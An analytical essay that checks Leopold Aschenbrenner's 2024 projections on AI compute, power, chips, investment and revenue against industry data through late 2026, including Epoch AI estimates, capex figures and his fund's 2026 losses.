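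In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in the *Forbes* article *Dig more coal – the PCs are coming* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could take half of the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high, and the predicted surge in demand never happened.

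The 1999 forecast is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations of electricity demand, including Aschenbrenner's. It is less relevant to demand today, because Huber and Mills were wrong about how much power computers were already using. The IEA estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, and that consumption at AI-focused ones grew 50% that year.

Patel and Dean countered their own argument by saying that technology companies can pay suppliers enough to remove the risk. The three big turbine makers expected to earn about $100 billion over five years from roughly 100 GW of turbines, and were investing about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If customers paid $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra money would cover twenty years of that investment. Patel and Dean put power generation at about 7% of a data center's cost, so buyers could afford to pay double for it.

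The turbine suppliers have since expanded, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. All three big makers are increasing production, and the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last through 2035, but they stressed that orders were coming from many industries (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*), so data centers will have to compete for the new capacity.

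The expansion is also slower than the growth in Aschenbrenner's table. GE Vernova plans to raise its output by half between 2026 and 2030, while he projects that the largest cluster will grow from 1 GW to 100 GW over the same period.

Workers could run short too. Patel and Dean noted that the 1.2 GW site at Abilene employed more than 5,000 people during construction. At that ratio, a 100 GW cluster would need about 417,000 workers. The United States has around 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Patel and Dean thought high pay could draw enough of them to data centers for the next few years.

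### Chips, packaging and memory

Aschenbrenner's chip calculation starts from the silicon wafer, the disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. He assumed 35 H100s per wafer, so 100 million H100-equivalents would take about 2.9 million wafers. He put TSMC's capacity in its three most advanced generations at 400,000 wafers a month:

- 150,000 of the 5-nanometer generation, which includes the H100
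- 100,000 of the newer 3-nanometer generation
- 150,000 of the older 7-nanometer generation

The two newer generations add up to 3 million wafers a year. Aschenbrenner bases his claim that one year of TSMC's output could supply the trillion-dollar cluster on this total. With the 7-nanometer lines included, the cluster would take about 60% of the year's wafers. TSMC couldn't give all its capacity to AI, let alone to one customer, but a builder could collect the chips over several years.

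Total demand is harder to meet, because Aschenbrenner expected AI alone to need four times TSMC's 2024 capacity by 2030. TSMC had doubled its capacity in about five years and would have to grow at least twice as fast. He thought TSMC would need dozens of new factories, each costing $20 billion and producing 100,000 wafers a month. He seems to have overestimated the number of factories, as he did the power. At his figure of 35 chips per wafer, each factory would make 42 million H100-equivalents a year, so about ten could make 400 million. Better chips would mean even fewer factories, since each wafer would hold more than 35 H100-equivalents.

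Funding these factories looks manageable. Patel and Dean calculated that TSMC had invested $150 billion in five years, and that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could cover the last three years of that investment. Aschenbrenner worried more that TSMC wouldn't try to build the factories, because it expected its AI business to grow by "only" 50% a year.

In the near term, he expected two other steps to limit the supply of AI chips: advanced packaging, which connects a processor to its memory, and production of the high-bandwidth memory itself. Both are more specialized than ordinary chip production, so manufacturers can't easily switch capacity from phone chips. He was right about memory. The IEA reported in April 2026 that a shortage had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. This makes his description of packaging and memory as comparatively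 "easy" to scale look optimistic, though a two-year shortage would still leave time to expand production before 2030.

### What a national project could build

The most detailed test of an all-out effort is *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI. It assumes that the US government starts a project that pools private computing resources and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. It also assumes political support and funding in order to focus on the physical limits.

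Berg and Ho estimated the size of the training run in two ways. The first assumes that the project spends $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP, for three years, with four-fifths going on hardware, and that computing per dollar improves 30% a year. A 100-day training run would then reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumes that the project gets most of those chips, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on about 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used and about two years ahead of the trend.

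Berg and Ho put the power needed at 7.4 GW, somewhat more than New York City's average use. American companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas plants in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. They admitted that plants of more than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. They also warned that a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers need time for trial runs no matter how much hardware they have.

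7.4 GW for 27 million H100-equivalents is 0.27 kilowatts each, about a quarter of Aschenbrenner's figure of 1 kilowatt. At that rate, his 100 million H100-equivalents would need 27 GW.

The figure of 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent may be too low, because it assumes a utilization of 40% as well as chips that become 40% more efficient each year. At that utilization, chips do 40% of the arithmetic they theoretically could, but in a training run they can still draw close to full power. If Berg and Ho cut the power in proportion to utilization, the full figure would be nearly 0.7 kilowatts, and 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 68 GW. But their estimate covers chips installed by 2027, and those of 2030 should be more efficient. The 24 GW that follows from the trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the safer estimate, since it depends only on measured gains in efficiency.

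Aschenbrenner expected developers to use better chips to get more computing from the same power. If each H100-equivalent needed 0.27 kilowatts, a 100 GW cluster would run about 370 million of them. At the Brookings price of $41 billion per GW, it would cost about $4 trillion.

### Forecasts of power demand

Later forecasts of the largest cluster are far below 100 GW. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), RAND extrapolated the growth in training and found that one site could need 8 GW by 2030. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest training runs in 2030. These forecasts and the 9 GW in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* are between a twenty-fifth and a sixth of Aschenbrenner's figure. The three aren't fully independent, because they extend similar trends and Epoch AI's researchers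 worked on two of them.

In April 2026, the IEA expected the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised this forecast to about 1,000 TWh in November, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster would use 876 TWh if it ran all year, nearly as much as the IEA forecasts for all data centers combined in 2030. The outlook also counts 93 large "AI factories", the IEA's term for data centers built specifically for AI. Their combined projected capacity is around 50 GW, about half that of Aschenbrenner's cluster, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026).

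Correcting for efficiency removes most of the difference between Aschenbrenner's projection of the whole industry's power demand and the IEA's. He projected that AI would use as much electricity in 2030 as the United States generates, about 4,250 TWh. If each H100-equivalent needs 240 watts by then rather than a kilowatt, that falls to about 1,000 TWh, close to the IEA's figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because he counted only the AI chips shipped in that one year. The same correction lowers his single cluster to 24 GW, which is still well above the other forecasts.

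A single site also can't draw on most of the grid's spare capacity. Patel and Dean cited a Duke University study which found that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers agreed to reduce their use for about 22 hours a year. But that capacity is spread across the country, and while a 100 MW data center can use a local surplus, no local grid has 10 GW to spare. A developer could use most of the 76 GW for training only by linking many separate sites.

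## What had been built and spent by December 2026

A year after the essays came out, a member of the online forum LessWrong checked them against public data up to June 2025. The member applied Aschenbrenner's growth rates to his 2024 figures to calculate what they implied for mid-2025: a largest cluster of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, $300 billion of investment, 15 to 20 million AI chips and about 3% of US electricity.

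The audit found that the industry totals were on track with Aschenbrenner's projections. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $320 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) for 2025, and chipmakers were on course to ship 12 to 16 million AI chips. But the largest known training jobs used only 100,000 to 150,000 chips, and revenue was growing more slowly than he had forecast.

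The audit's weakest finding was on power. It put AI at 2.3% to 2.9% of US electricity, but that included 7 to 9 GW of capacity that companies had contracted or were still building. Without that capacity, AI's share is about 1% by the audit's own figures.

By late 2026, most of Aschenbrenner's entries for that year had come true:

| Entry for 2026 | Aschenbrenner's figure | Situation in late 2026 | Result |
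|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, computing | ~1 million H100-equivalents | 1.1 million at one site | Met by a site, not by a known training run |
| Largest cluster, power | ~1 GW | 1.04 GW at one site, just over 100 MW in the largest known training run | Same |
| Largest cluster, cost | Tens of billions | $36 billion | Met by a site |
| Total AI investment | ~$500 billion | $550–800 billion | Exceeded |
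| AI power as a share of US electricity | 5% | ~6% at full power, already by the end of 2025 | Met |
| AI revenue of one large technology company | $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | About $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Probably missed |

### The largest site

In September 2024, the largest data center was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same number as in Aschenbrenner's 2024 row. Its successor, Colossus 2, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), that site has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, 946 MW of power for its computing hardware and a cost of $35.8 billion.

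Aschenbrenner's growth rate of 3.2-fold a year is close to the 3.3-fold rate for the single-site record, but the comparison is based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that varied the data within its margins of error, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

Aschenbrenner assumed a constant 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which was about right for 2026 but looks far too high for 2030. Colossus 2 uses 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the hardware alone, or about 1.2 with Epoch AI's standard allowance for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI found that the record for power doubles only every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing, so power per H100-equivalent falls over time.

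### Why a site is not a training run

A data center's capacity is an upper limit on what one developer could train there. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and each can divide its share among training, experiments and inference. Meta's chief executive told investors that its Llama 4 model was training on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, but a commenter on the LessWrong audit pointed out that the model used only 32,000.

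Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which tracks Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest known training run at just over 100 MW. That is about a tenth of Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 and matches his figure for 2024. The data page *Power & grid demand* lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run on record, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 25 times as many as GPT-4's. Aschenbrenner projected that the 2026 cluster would have 100 times the computing power of GPT-4's.

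Both figures may be too low, since developers disclose little about their newest models. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Aschenbrenner, who expected a developer to use its cluster for experiments and other models as well as for one big run. Still, he meant a cluster that one developer could devote to training. A site of that size now exists, but there is no public evidence that anyone has devoted a whole one to training.

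### The 10 GW entry for 2028

The biggest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that it will have 2.26 GW for computing hardware when Microsoft completes it in 2028. Cooling would raise the total to about 2.7 GW, roughly a quarter of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW. At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, Fairwater would cost about $86 billion, compared with the hundreds of billions in Aschenbrenner's table.

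The shortfall in computing is smaller. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, while Aschenbrenner projected 10 million for that year. Fairwater will have about 5 million if its chips are as efficient as Hyperion's.

Companies have been building data centers on empty land in under two years, so a larger site could still open before the end of 2028. But construction would have to start soon, and the developer would have to get power much faster than most now can.

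OpenAI's Stargate program has a 10 GW target. Quartz (2026) reported that the program had reached about 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of estimated investment. Those figures resemble Aschenbrenner's projection for 2028, but they cover separate sites in Texas, New Mexico, Michigan and elsewhere. The sites would count as one training cluster only if OpenAI could link them for a single run. Developers have trained models across several campuses, but so far only models smaller than the leading ones.

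### Total investment

Four companies have probably spent more than the $500 billion that Aschenbrenner projected for the whole world. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their planned capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, and another quarter like the third, when they spent $210 billion, would bring them to their planned total.

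Only part of this spending is for AI. Amazon's total includes its retail business, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for about 65% of its capex in the third quarter. If that share holds for the year, excluding Amazon's non-AWS spending leaves about $650 billion for the four companies. Some of that pays for ordinary cloud computing. If AI accounts for three quarters of the original total, it receives about $550 billion, which is still above $500 billion before counting any other company or country. Roeloffs reported that TS Lombard's worldwide forecast was $800 billion.

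The four companies' capex rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, by Quartz's figures, and they plan to raise it by about 77% in 2026. That is a little slower than the yearly doubling Aschenbrenner assumed, although the AI part has probably grown faster than the rest. Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027.

### Why the GDP shares differ

Published estimates of AI's share of US GDP in 2026 run from 0.8% to more than 2%, mostly because they count different things.

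| Estimate | What it counts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, AI only | US data center construction, networking, and computer spending above its earlier trend | ~0.8% |
| Epoch AI, all computing | The same, plus the computer spending that the earlier trend would predict | ~1.5% |
| TS Lombard | US spending on AI and data centers | ~2% |
| Klein | All capex of five technology companies | ~2% |
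| TS Lombard's world total | Worldwide AI spending divided by US GDP | ~2.6% |

The two lowest figures, both for the first quarter of 2026, come from *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). Epoch AI describes a method that extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and attributes only the growth above it to AI. This avoids counting office laptops as AI spending, but it would miss any AI spending that replaced ordinary purchases.

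Epoch AI confuses the two measures in its own summary of the study. It gives 1.4% for AI data centers, hardware and networking, "up from 0.7%". But 0.7% was the average for all computing infrastructure before the boom, so the 1.4% must also be for all computing infrastructure. The figure for AI alone is 0.8%.

*The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) compares the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, about $150 billion in the first quarter, with US GDP. This capex includes Amazon's warehouses and data centers abroad, which Juniewicz leaves out. The last row of the table is the right one for checking Aschenbrenner's projection because it uses the same mismatched ratio as his 3% for 2027. His $500 billion for 2026 would have been about 1.6% of US GDP.

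All five figures measure spending without subtracting imported chips. GDP subtracts imports, which is why Furman found a much smaller effect on output. But GDP may subtract too much. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, official statistics miss most of the value that Nvidia adds to the US economy and so understated GDP growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points over the past year.

### Electricity

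AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power by the end of 2025, according to a summary of Epoch AI's data by the website Tech Jack Solutions. This fits a separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) of about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing worldwide, which would draw 28 GW at 1.4 kilowatts each.

Running 30 GW all year would take about 6% of US electricity production. Data centers don't run at full power all the time, but even at 80% the share would be 5%. Companies have added a lot of capacity since. These percentages compare worldwide demand with US production, as Aschenbrenner's table does.

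### Revenue

Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to double every six months. Starting from about $2 billion a year in February 2024, he forecast that one large technology company would reach $10 billion by early 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026. These are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Doubling $2 billion every six months gives only $50 billion to $60 billion by mid-2026, so his $100 billion forecast was higher than his own growth rate implied.

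The first date proved right, as Microsoft reported an AI run rate of $13 billion in January 2025. No published figure comes close to confirming the second. Microsoft's whole Azure cloud business took in $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). At that rate, about $133 billion a year, AI would have to make up three quarters of Azure's revenue to reach $100 billion. A year earlier, Azure's total annual rate was about $90 billion, much of it from ordinary cloud services.

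Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $100 billion a year by September. The industry therefore reached Aschenbrenner's figure within months of his date, but across two companies. That is a near miss for a forecast that required roughly fiftyfold growth in a little over two years.

### Paying for it

Until recently, the big technology companies could cover the buildout from their profits, but that is ending. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the past twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald found that it was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a bill for chip inventory.

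InternetUA reported that the companies now rely more on debt, share issues and leasing deals. Growth in the older businesses that fund them is slowing. Amazon's advertising revenue rose 11% in the third quarter, its slowest growth since the company began reporting it separately. Much of the future spending doesn't yet appear as capex. Alphabet alone has promised $924 billion in future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases that haven't started and other obligations. These contracts make a sudden drop in spending less likely, but would make such a drop more painful.

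Investors reacted badly to the autumn results. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value, a record for the company, and Meta's shares fell about 10%. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) linked the fall in technology shares to fears about the spending and its effect on cash flow.

The companies had not cut spending in response to lower share prices by the end of October. Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Lower share prices could still slow the buildout later by making it more expensive to raise money.

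### Aschenbrenner's fund and his 2026 letter

Aschenbrenner's investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, gained 439% in the first half of 2026. It had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares, and when they fell, it nearly collapsed in July and sold most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

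A Chinese account, Huxiu's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), says the fund's main holdings fell by more than 30% in a month and its lenders demanded more collateral. The shares the fund sold rose by 15% to 29% within about a day. Huxiu also cites the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, who blamed the size of the fund's positions rather than its bet on AI.

Damodaran's distinction also applies to the projection. The four big companies set a capex record in the same quarter that the fund lost 65%. An investor can be right about construction and still go broke by borrowing too much or overpaying for shares. Likewise, the 439% gain is not evidence that anyone will build a trillion-dollar cluster, because it came from borrowed money and from share prices, which reflect what other investors expect.

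In a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. According to Huxiu, he forecasts that the leading labs' revenue will grow about fourfold a year and that OpenAI and Anthropic together could pass a run rate of $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He also expects effective computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, to grow about tenfold a year.

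Both growth rates are the same as in 2024. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, and in the essays, hardware and algorithms each added half an order of magnitude a year. At fourfold growth a year, $100 billion in September 2026 becomes only about $570 billion by the end of 2027. To reach $1 trillion by then at the same rate, the two companies would need about $250 billion by the end of 2026.

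Aschenbrenner also has more at stake now than when he wrote the essays. His fund is betting on Anthropic, and *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) notes that Aschenbrenner's wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. Huxiu objected that much of the letter's evidence on AI speeding up AI research comes from the companies themselves, and that the letter extends straight lines on a logarithmic chart.

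### How commentators have judged him

The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the letter as a summary of how far apart Silicon Valley and Wall Street have drifted. Stephen Witt is more generous about the 2024 essays in his New Yorker profile, *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.* He lists four predictions, including that AI infrastructure spending would rival the US defense budget by 2027, and concludes that "all this has occurred".

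That is fair for total spending, if "rival" means coming close. But Witt's list, which Varun quotes, leaves out the two forecasts with the weakest record: the size of the largest training cluster and one company's AI revenue.

The writer Philipp Dubach checked the forecasts more systematically in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) and found that by May 2026 most of those on technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. He credited Aschenbrenner with predicting that power would be the main constraint and natural gas the way around it, though he thought a careful reader of industry reports could have worked out much of this. Some of his evidence is thin. For example, he counts AMD's forecast of a $400 billion chip market in 2027 in Aschenbrenner's favor because AMD has reaffirmed it, which doesn't show that the forecast is right.

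Dubach judged the political forecasts much more harshly. The leading labs had not merged into a national project, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars for computing and power, and the government had loosened export controls on chips, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten. Some of those forecasts run to 2028 or later, so Dubach called his verdict provisional. For now, the larger clusters in Aschenbrenner's table depend on the willingness of companies and their investors to pay for them.
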